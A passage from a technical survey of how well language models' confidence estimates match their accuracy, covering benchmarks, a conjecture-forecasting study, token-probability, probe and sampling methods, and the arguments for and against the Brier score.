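Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another recent model, was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right more often than that.

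The results for GPT-5 do not support the idea that more reasoning generally worsens calibration. Its Brier score was better at standard and high effort than at low effort, and the differences in ECE were no larger than the variation between runs.

Models are worse calibrated on much harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert-written questions that mix specialised knowledge with difficult reasoning. Its calibration error resembles the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. When the test first appeared, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. In August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50. In a September 2026 update, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had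 an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. The next two models had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51, so difficulty alone does not determine how badly calibrated a model is.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores from February 2026, including an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode. The same model was underconfident on the easier questions of ConfidenceBench, as expected from the hard-easy effect.

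The choice of questions also exaggerates the overconfidence. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time answered it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and gets 20 of them wrong. On a test of only those 20 questions, the model would have 80% confidence and no right answers. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably share many of the older models' mistakes. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect because they cause some right answers to be marked wrong. According to the encyclopedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

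### One hundred conjectures

The largest gap between a recent model's confidence and its results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues compared the forecasts of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra with its results on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes.

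They asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half moderately known. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99. It then worked on all of them until September 1, with web search, computation and several copies of itself running in parallel.

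The researchers excluded thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, two from the model itself while it was preparing the list and six from other researchers. Three more turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. The last two were missing a condition in their written statements, and the model solved them as written but not as intended.

Of the remaining 87, the model resolved nine, with the core of each argument checked in the proof language Lean. Other researchers resolved three during the same period, and 75 stayed open. The model's average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but its success rate was 0.103.

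| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 0.5 for every problem would have given. The exclusions made little difference to the ECE, which was 0.494 for the original hundred.

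The forecasts were better at ranking the problems (AUROC 0.714) than at estimating the model's chance of solving them. The model solved four of the 17 problems that had forecasts of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70.

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. It would show that a conjecture followed from a simpler claim, then fail to prove that claim. Only one problem had a forecast of 0.90, and it reduced to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove.

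The model's choice of its own problems does not explain its overconfidence. The selection depended on its forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster should succeed on about 60% of the problems to which it gives 60%, however many less promising ones it left out. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by contrast, selected questions that models had failed, which makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. Because of the model's selection, the study has no forecasts below 0.50, so it cannot show whether the model recognises hopeless problems.

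The ranking result is much less certain than the overconfidence. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems, each solved by a single line of argument. When the researchers accounted for such groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC on the 92 problems open at the time of the forecasts was 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance level of 0.5. The only success among the moderately known problems had one of the lowest forecasts.

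The researchers also did not show that the model put similar effort into each problem. If it worked harder on those it had rated highly, its forecasts would have helped produce the successes they appeared to predict. It is also unclear how much work the model assumed when making the forecasts, because the original list allowed several weeks for an investigation, while the paper describes one or two sessions. More work might have brought more successes, but matching the average forecast would have required about 45 more.

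The model gave all of these probabilities before it began its attempts, whereas Yoon and colleagues asked for confidence after the reasoning. A model that starts at 0.90 could still lower its estimate when it reaches an inequality it cannot prove, but Khaitan and colleagues report no forecasts made during the attempts.

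## The view that confidence should be read from the computation

Several researchers argue that confidence inferred from token probabilities, activations or repeated samples is better evidence of whether an answer is right than a number the model writes on request. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kumaran's finding that stated confidence mainly reflects how willing a model is to commit to an answer. If so, rescaling the stated number adjusts a measure of that willingness rather than of correctness, and it is better to take confidence from another source.

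Stated confidence does depend on the computation, however, since Kumaran and colleagues traced it to the model's activations. They also found that these activations explain differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. The dispute is therefore partly about how much information is lost between the activations and the written number.

### Token confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use only the probabilities of the next token. Their method, DeepConf, takes the k most likely candidates at position i and computes

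C_i = −(1/k) × Σ log P_i(j), for j = 1 to k

where P_i(j) is the probability of the j-th candidate. The score is high when the model is sure of the next token. This may seem the wrong way round, but when one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, and these raise the average. With three candidates at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, C is 3.08. At 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is only 1.11.

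DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of the last 2,048 tokens and scores the attempt by the lowest of these averages. Fu and colleagues chose the lowest because an average over the whole attempt can hide a short breakdown among thousands of confident tokens. They associate such breakdowns with repeated low-confidence words such as "wait" and "however".

The window average is available during generation, so it can also serve to stop an attempt:

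1. The model completes 16 attempts at the problem, and DeepConf computes the lowest-window score of each.
2. DeepConf sets a threshold from these scores. The strict version uses a threshold that about 10% of the 16 attempts would pass, and the lenient version one that about 90% would pass.
3. The model starts new attempts, and DeepConf stops any attempt whose current window falls below the threshold.
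4. The completed attempts vote on the answer, with more weight for those with higher confidence. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weight, or after 512 attempts.

The table compares the strict version with an ordinary majority vote among 512 complete attempts. All the problems come from mathematics competitions.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
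| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

These figures combine the saving from stopping weak attempts with the saving from ending the vote once the answers agree. Fu and colleagues attribute the occasional losses in accuracy to problems on which the model is confident but wrong.

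A DeepConf score of 3.08 does not correspond to any particular success rate, so the ECE and the Brier score do not apply until someone fits a mapping from scores to probabilities. DeepConf takes its threshold from other attempts at the same problem, so it compares attempts within a problem, which is what an operator deciding which run to stop would want. However, Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that in one small model the score mostly tracks the attempt's length.

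Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. This does not directly contradict Fu and colleagues, because Althoubi used eight attempts per problem and never discarded the least confident ones, the step that produced DeepConf's largest gains.

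A simpler method uses only the probability of the tokens in the final answer. It suits reasoning models poorly because, as Kumaran points out, their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. By the time the model writes the answer, the reasoning has usually settled it. Althoubi fitted a formula that uses six signals to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers are correct, with its reasoning mode on and off. The weight on answer-token probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. With reasoning on and the other five signals equal, a higher answer-token probability therefore lowered the predicted chance that the answer was correct.

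The result also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored the same answers from five non-reasoning models in different contexts. The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed only the question, and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so the choice of context determined which method scored higher.

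### Probes

A probe learns from examples which patterns of activation go with right answers. The researcher collects many attempts, marks each one right or wrong, and records the activations h at a chosen layer and token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, then estimates

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The language model itself does not change, and the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a run. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) applied probes to the intermediate answers in a reasoning chain, so that the model could stop once it had a correct one.

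Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the activations at the last token before the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE on new TriviaQA questions was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a factual dataset the probe was not trained on, the figures were 0.014 and 0.529. Across four factual datasets and two models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. Its AUROC was also higher in every comparison, which could not be achieved just by rescaling stated confidence.

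In mathematics, the ranking carried over from TriviaQA but the probabilities were no longer calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained separately in each subject nearly halved the calibration error on factual recall and logical reasoning but brought only modest gains in mathematics. Probes may also succeed partly by recognising hard problems. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists problem difficulty among the things that predict correctness without any information about the attempt.

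Users who reach a model only through a text interface cannot run a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore replaced the stated confidence in Qwen3-14B's own outputs with the probe's estimates and fine-tuned the model's base version on the result. On the three factual sets outside the training data, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Suitable training can therefore make a model's stated confidence reflect much of what the probe finds.

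### Predicting the answer before the model gives it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, not whether that choice would be right. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance, so they used attention probes, which learn which tokens in a prefix matter most and combine their activations. They trained these probes on prefixes of random length so that they would work at any point in an attempt.

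On MMLU questions, the probes could often identify the final answer long before another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could infer it from the text so far. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 writes that it needs to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and goes through all four options three times, but the probe gives over 90% to the eventual answer from the first step. In 215 of 522 attempts, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe and Gemini improved at about the same rate, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was still working out the answer as it wrote.

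The DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, although Boppana and colleagues had trained them only on MMLU. The researchers then simulated stopping each attempt once the probe's confidence in one option reached a threshold and taking that option as the answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's performance with full attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of performance.

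This is good evidence that activations can show when further reasoning is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they can show when an attempt is going to fail. A probe will also be confident when the model has settled on the wrong option. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 is right so often that predicting its answer is nearly the same task as predicting the right answer, but on hard problems the two answers can differ. A proof or a program also has no list of four options for a probe to choose from.

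### Forecasts of real events

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested probes on models that answer questions about future news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was trained for this task with reinforcement learning, while the two GLM models had no such training. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
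|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence in all three models. Eternis-Forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. But its probe ranked the answers no better than its stated confidence did. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ranking advantage was no longer statistically clear once the researchers removed attempts whose reasoning already contained the answer.

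The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from thousands of attempts with known outcomes, while the stated confidence was not corrected. Stated confidence ranked Eternis-Forecaster's answers as well as the probes did, so a simple correction fitted to the same outcomes might remove much of its calibration error.

Sarfati and colleagues included corrected confidence in a test on 580 attempts at competition mathematics. One of the two models had been trained to calibrate its stated confidence. After a further correction, that confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe had the better AUROC, 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. Here the probe's advantage was in ranking, not calibration, the reverse of the result for Eternis-Forecaster.

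On the news questions, the chain of reasoning added little that a probe could detect. Probes for Eternis-Forecaster already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A larger model from the same family, when forced to answer immediately, gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions. An operator monitoring such an attempt would learn little beyond what was available at the start.

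### Agreement between samples

The third method is to run the model several times and measure how often the answers agree. It assumes that a model that can't determine the answer will produce a different one each time. Each extra sample requires another full chain of reasoning, so the number of samples needed strongly affects how much compute the method uses.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With eight samples, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.794 in mathematics, compared with 0.814 for stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer. Agreement also scored lower in science and the humanities. It did worst with two samples, partly because two answers can only match or differ, so many questions get the same score. An equal mix of agreement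 and stated confidence reached 0.842 in mathematics with only two samples. Each method seems to catch errors that the other misses, which is a reason not to replace stated confidence entirely.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) obtained a much better result for agreement by using 100 samples. To get some of the benefit from a single response, they developed BASC, which learns to predict how often a model would repeat an answer if asked again.

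Estimating that rate for one question takes many samples, but BASC needs only averages over many questions. Suppose the model answers 100 questions with roughly the same token probability, then answers each once more. If 65 of the second answers match the first, the average rate of agreement for answers with that token probability is about 65%. Each pair of answers is a noisy but unbiased observation of the rate for its own question, so the errors average out over many questions.

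BASC works in two stages. The first produces a score for each response, which can be its token probability or the output of a probe trained to predict whether a second answer will match. The second takes new questions with two responses each and fits a step function from the score to the observed rate of agreement, constrained so that a higher score never gives a lower confidence. Neither stage requires the correct answers. Afterwards the model answers each question once, and BASC converts that response's score into a probability.

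Zollo and colleagues averaged the results over 36 combinations of nine models and five sets of questions.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a trained probe | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

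BASC removed most of token probability's calibration error but did not improve its ranking of answers. The trained probe ranked answers somewhat better, but still much worse than 100 samples did.

BASC's mathematical guarantee covers whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its attempts, the ideal BASC confidence is 0.9. Althoubi's experiments suggest that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B matched was 0.297 with reasoning off and 0.487 with it on, and the chance also rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Agreement was still the strongest single signal Althoubi tested, partly because reasoning also reduces the number of errors.

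Another drawback of agreement for monitoring is that it requires finished answers. BASC doesn't need the extra samples, but it also scores a complete response. Of the three approaches, only token confidence and probes have produced estimates from the prefix of a single attempt.

### The EACL benchmark

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper presented at EACL, reports much smaller benefits from activations. The benchmark contains 347,496 attempts from six open models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. The estimators were trained on ten sets of questions and tested on six others in mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. These are the averages for some of the methods.

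| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| Probe on intermediate answers | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| Sequence model on activations | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.653 |
| Graph network on activations | 0.154 | 0.217 | 0.659 |
| Text classifier | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| Text classifier with reasoning structure | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |

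The probe, which followed the 2025 work on intermediate answers, was better calibrated than stated confidence but no better at ranking answers. More complex methods raised the AUROC to about 0.66, but adding further complexity did not improve it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that performance is limited by the information in the activations, at least when an estimator receives one set of activations for each section of the reasoning.

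The highest AUROC came from a separate language model that read only the written reasoning. Its lead is too small, compared with the variation between models, to show that text is the better source. But if activations held much extra information about correctness, the methods that used them should have scored higher. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' own figures also show little sign, among the best methods, of the persistent trade-off they describe between calibration and ranking. The text classifier with the lowest ECE was within 0.002 of the highest AUROC.

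The benchmark is a harder test than most others because its estimators had to work on unfamiliar sets of questions. However, it has limits that matter for monitoring. The researchers capped each attempt at 4,096 tokens and left out agreement between samples because of the compute it requires. Each model answered each question only once, so none of the AUROC figures compares attempts at the same problem.

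## The case for the Brier score

The usual measures sometimes rank the same kinds of confidence differently. In the comparison by Zollo and colleagues, agreement among 100 samples had a worse ECE than BASC on token probability but a much better Brier score. Defenders of the Brier score think such cases should be decided by it. They argue that honest forecasts get the best expected score, and that the score equals the average loss from the decisions people would make with the forecasts.

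In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) take the strongest position, which is to use calibration measures only during development, to check whether a system's probabilities need correcting. If one system has better ECE and another has better accuracy, reporting both metrics doesn't settle which to choose, whereas a proper scoring rule gives a single score to compare them by.

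### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the forecaster states c. The score is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so its expected value is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

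The Brier score has to square the distance between forecast and outcome to encourage honest forecasts. If it used the plain distance, a forecaster who believed an event had a probability of 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1, and so would do better to exaggerate.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, draws two practical lessons from the formula. Being off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability. The p(1 − p) term adds far more, 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, so even perfect forecasts score worse on uncertain cases. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect forecaster should expect a score of about 0.167. A lower score on a different set of questions therefore need not mean better forecasting.

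The same term gives a baseline for ConfidenceBench, the multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse.

### Calibration without knowledge

ECE does not reward honesty in this way, because a forecaster can bring it to zero by always forecasting the base rate. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) illustrates the problem with a place where it rains every other day. The table shows this example with the ECE added.

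| Forecast on wet and dry days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who always says 50% has the same ECE as the one who is always right, and a better ECE than the one who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day. Yet anyone could tell from the third forecaster's numbers exactly which days will be wet. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, so calibration alone doesn't prove expertise.

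Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same objection to ECE for language models. The Brier score requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Most benchmarks could provide these, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine recent technical reports and model cards they checked, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

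### Murphy's decomposition

A single number does not explain why a forecast scored well or badly. For that, defenders split the score into parts.

Sort the answers into groups that share a forecast. In a group with forecast c and success rate r, the average score is r(1 − r) + (c − r)², which is the earlier formula with the observed rate in place of the true probability. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share of the answers, gives

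Brier score = average of (c − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published this version in 1963. Ten years later, Allan Murphy split the second average as well. Let b be the base rate. The variance of all the outcomes, b(1 − b), consists of the variance within the groups and the spread of the groups' success rates around b:

b(1 − b) = average of r(1 − r) + average of (r − b)²

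Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, presents this step as an application of the law of total variance. Solving for the average of r(1 − r) and substituting it gives Murphy's formula:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is the average of (c − r)². Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better.
- **Resolution** is the average of (r − b)². It is high when the groups have very different success rates.
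- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b), the score of a constant forecast at the base rate.

In the ten-answer example, the five answers with 0.9 confidence had a success rate of 0.8, the five with 0.6 confidence had a success rate of 0.4, and the base rate was 0.6.

- Reliability: ½ × (0.9 − 0.8)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025
- Resolution: ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040
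- Uncertainty: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240

The Brier score is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225, as before. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have more resolution than reliability error, because otherwise the constant forecast would do at least as well. These forecasts narrowly meet that condition, with a resolution of 0.040 and a reliability error of 0.025.

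In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for 87 open conjectures fail badly. The following results group the forecasts into the ranges 0.50–0.59, 0.60–0.69 and so on.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| 87 conjectures | 0.267 | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.350 |

The published score, 0.351, differs slightly because the forecasts within each range were not identical. Most of the score comes from miscalibration, which a correction could remove, but the corrected forecasts would still not be very informative. They would score about 0.083, compared with 0.093 for giving every conjecture the same 10.3% probability.

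The uncertainty term also affects comparisons between models. A more accurate model has a different base rate, so its Brier score can be lower even if its confidence is no more informative. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses a skill score, which is the percentage by which a model's Brier score improves on that of a constant forecast equal to its accuracy. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, 0.103. Their accuracies were 76.0% and 82.7%, so their constant forecasts would score 0.182 and 0.143. The skill score is therefore about 44% for Claude and 28% for Gemini.

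### Refinement

Sanders's second average, r(1 − r), is now usually called refinement. Foster and Hart explain it by treating each group as a bin and the forecast as its label. Changing the label does not change which answers are in the bin, and the label with the lowest squared error is the bin's success rate. Refinement is therefore the lowest Brier score achievable by relabelling the forecasts.

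In the ten-answer example, the best labels, 0.8 and 0.4, gave a score of 0.200, which equals uncertainty minus resolution (0.240 − 0.040). The remaining 0.025 of the original score came from bad labels. Foster and Hart regard refinement as the measure of expertise because a forecaster needs knowledge to sort the cases well, while anyone with a record of past outcomes can correct the labels.

That correction uses outcomes the forecaster did not have at the time. Foster and Hart prove that nearly the same improvement is possible in real time by replacing each forecast with the success rate on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. This works in the long run for any sequence of outcomes.

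Finding the success rates is harder when a model states finely graded numbers such as 87 or 23. If every answer has its own forecast, each group contains one answer and has a success rate of 0 or 1. Refinement is then zero, and the whole score counts as miscalibration. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that merges neighbouring forecasts until the success rate never falls as the forecast rises. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains that three Brier scores are then enough to find Murphy's terms. Reliability is the original score minus the corrected forecasts' score (0.225 − 0.200), and resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the corrected forecasts' score (0.240 − 0.200).

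Relabelling forecasts cannot restore information that the forecaster ignored. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that succeeded in nine of ten runs at one task and one of ten at another. A monitor that could tell the tasks apart but gave every run 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Giving 0.9 to runs of the first task and 0.1 to runs of the second would lower the score to 0.09, but relabelling could not achieve this because every run has the same forecast. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls the difference of 0.16 grouping loss. The Brier score includes this loss in full, while ECE omits it.

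### The score as an average cost

The second main argument connects the score to decisions. Suppose an operator must accept or reject a model's answer. Accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of t and rejecting a right one incurs a loss of 1 − t, where t is between 0 and 1. If t is 0.9, the loss from accepting a wrong answer is nine times the loss from rejecting a right one.

If the answer has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)t and rejecting it has an expected loss of p(1 − t). Accepting has the lower expected loss when p is greater than t, and the two losses are equal when p = t. An operator who trusts the forecast c should therefore accept whenever c is at least t.

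Now add up the losses over all values of t for a single answer with forecast c.

**If the answer is right**, the operator loses something only by rejecting it, which happens when t is above c. The loss is then 1 − t:

∫ from c to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − c)²/2

**If the answer is wrong**, the operator loses something only by accepting it, which happens when t is at or below c. The loss is then t:

∫ from 0 to c of t dt = c²/2

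Doubling these gives (1 − c)² and c², the squared error for each outcome. The average over all the answers is the Brier score.

Tasche gives this proof, but the result is much older. Flores and colleagues trace it to Shuford and others in 1966, and its interpretation to Schervish in 1989. Flores and colleagues omit the doubling when they state the theorem, although with costs of t and 1 − t the average loss is only half the Brier score. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) make the two costs add up to 2, so no doubling is needed.

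The proof lets an operator who does not yet know the costs, or whose users have different costs, read the Brier score as the expected loss over all the possible costs. The operator can also compare two monitors without first deciding how much calibration matters relative to ranking. The score is also attractive as a training reward because of its link to honest forecasts and good decisions.

### The Brier curve

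The Brier curve shows the individual losses that the Brier score averages. It plots twice the loss at each t against t, and the area under it is the Brier score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the name in 2011, though others had drawn such curves before.

For the ten answers with their original forecasts, the curve has three parts:

1. Up to t = 0.6, the operator accepts everything. Four of the ten answers are wrong, so the doubled loss is 2 × 0.4 × t = 0.8t.
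2. Above 0.6 and up to 0.9, the operator accepts only the answers at 0.9. One of them is wrong and two of the rejected answers are right, which gives 2 × [0.1t + 0.2(1 − t)] = 0.4 − 0.2t.
3. Above 0.9, the operator rejects everything, including six right answers. The doubled loss is 1.2(1 − t).

The areas under these parts are 0.144, 0.075 and 0.006, which add up to 0.225. The table compares this curve with the curves for the corrected forecasts and a constant forecast at the base rate.

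| t | Original (0.9 and 0.6) | Corrected (0.8 and 0.4) | Constant (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Area under the curve | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.240 |

Correcting the forecasts helps only where it changes a decision, when t is between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9. The area between the original and corrected curves is the reliability term, 0.025. The area between the corrected and constant curves is the resolution, 0.040.

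In this table, the corrected forecasts are never worse than the originals. Tasche proves in general that perfectly calibrating a forecast cannot raise the expected loss at any t, and neither can replacing it with the true probability given all the available information. An operator can therefore improve a forecast in either way without knowing the costs in advance.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding two lines to the plot, one for accepting everything and one for rejecting everything. A forecast is useful at a given t only if its curve lies below both. In the example, these lines are 0.8t and 1.2(1 − t), and even the corrected forecasts fall below both only when t is between 0.4 and 0.8. At t = 0.5, where both mistakes are weighted equally, the height of the curve is the share of wrong decisions, so a comparison based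 on accuracy uses only that point.

### What the average assumes

The proof gives every value of t the same weight. Accepting a wrong answer is at least nine times as bad as rejecting a right one only when t is between 0.9 and 1, so all such situations together receive a tenth of the weight. In the ten-answer example, they contribute 0.006 of the 0.225. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, divides the loss at each t by t(1 − t) before summing, so it gives more weight to values of t near 0 and 1. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that all proper scoring rules have a decomposition like Murphy's, so a defender could change the weights and keep the rest of the argument.

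The costs of the two mistakes must also add up to the same total at every t. As Millard and colleagues point out, one cost therefore has to fall by exactly as much as the other rises. This condition fails for an operator if rerunning an attempt always costs the same but the harm from a wrong answer varies from task to task.

The operator must also take the forecasts at face value. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models with Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.24. The second has the lower expected loss when users set their threshold equal to t. If users instead rank the cases and let t determine what share to put in each class, the first model has the lower expected loss, at 0.188 compared with 0.248. Flores and colleagues likewise recommend the Brier score when decisions are independent, and ranking measures such as AUROC when there is a fixed quota, as when a reviewer has time to check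 only twenty answers.

Assel and others objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over costs that no doctor would consider plausible, and an average of that kind can favour the wrong forecast for a particular use. Flores and colleagues accept the point but keep the method. They average the loss only over a plausible range of t, from a to b:

1. Raise any forecast below a to a, lower any forecast above b to b, and compute the Brier score.
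2. Subtract the score that perfect forecasts of 0 and 1 would get after the same adjustment.
3. Divide by b − a.

For the ten answers and a range from 0.8 to 0.9, this gives (0.285 − 0.262)/0.1 = 0.23 for the original forecasts. The constant forecast gets 0.18, which is better in this range, although its ordinary Brier score is worse.

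## The case that the Brier score hides what a monitor needs

Critics of the Brier score accept the proof that it equals an average loss, but they object to the averaging. An operator watches particular runs and weighs false alarms against missed errors in a particular way. A score averaged over all runs and all such weightings can rank two monitors wrongly for that operator, or hide errors that would change a decision.

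### A worse score for the more useful forecasts

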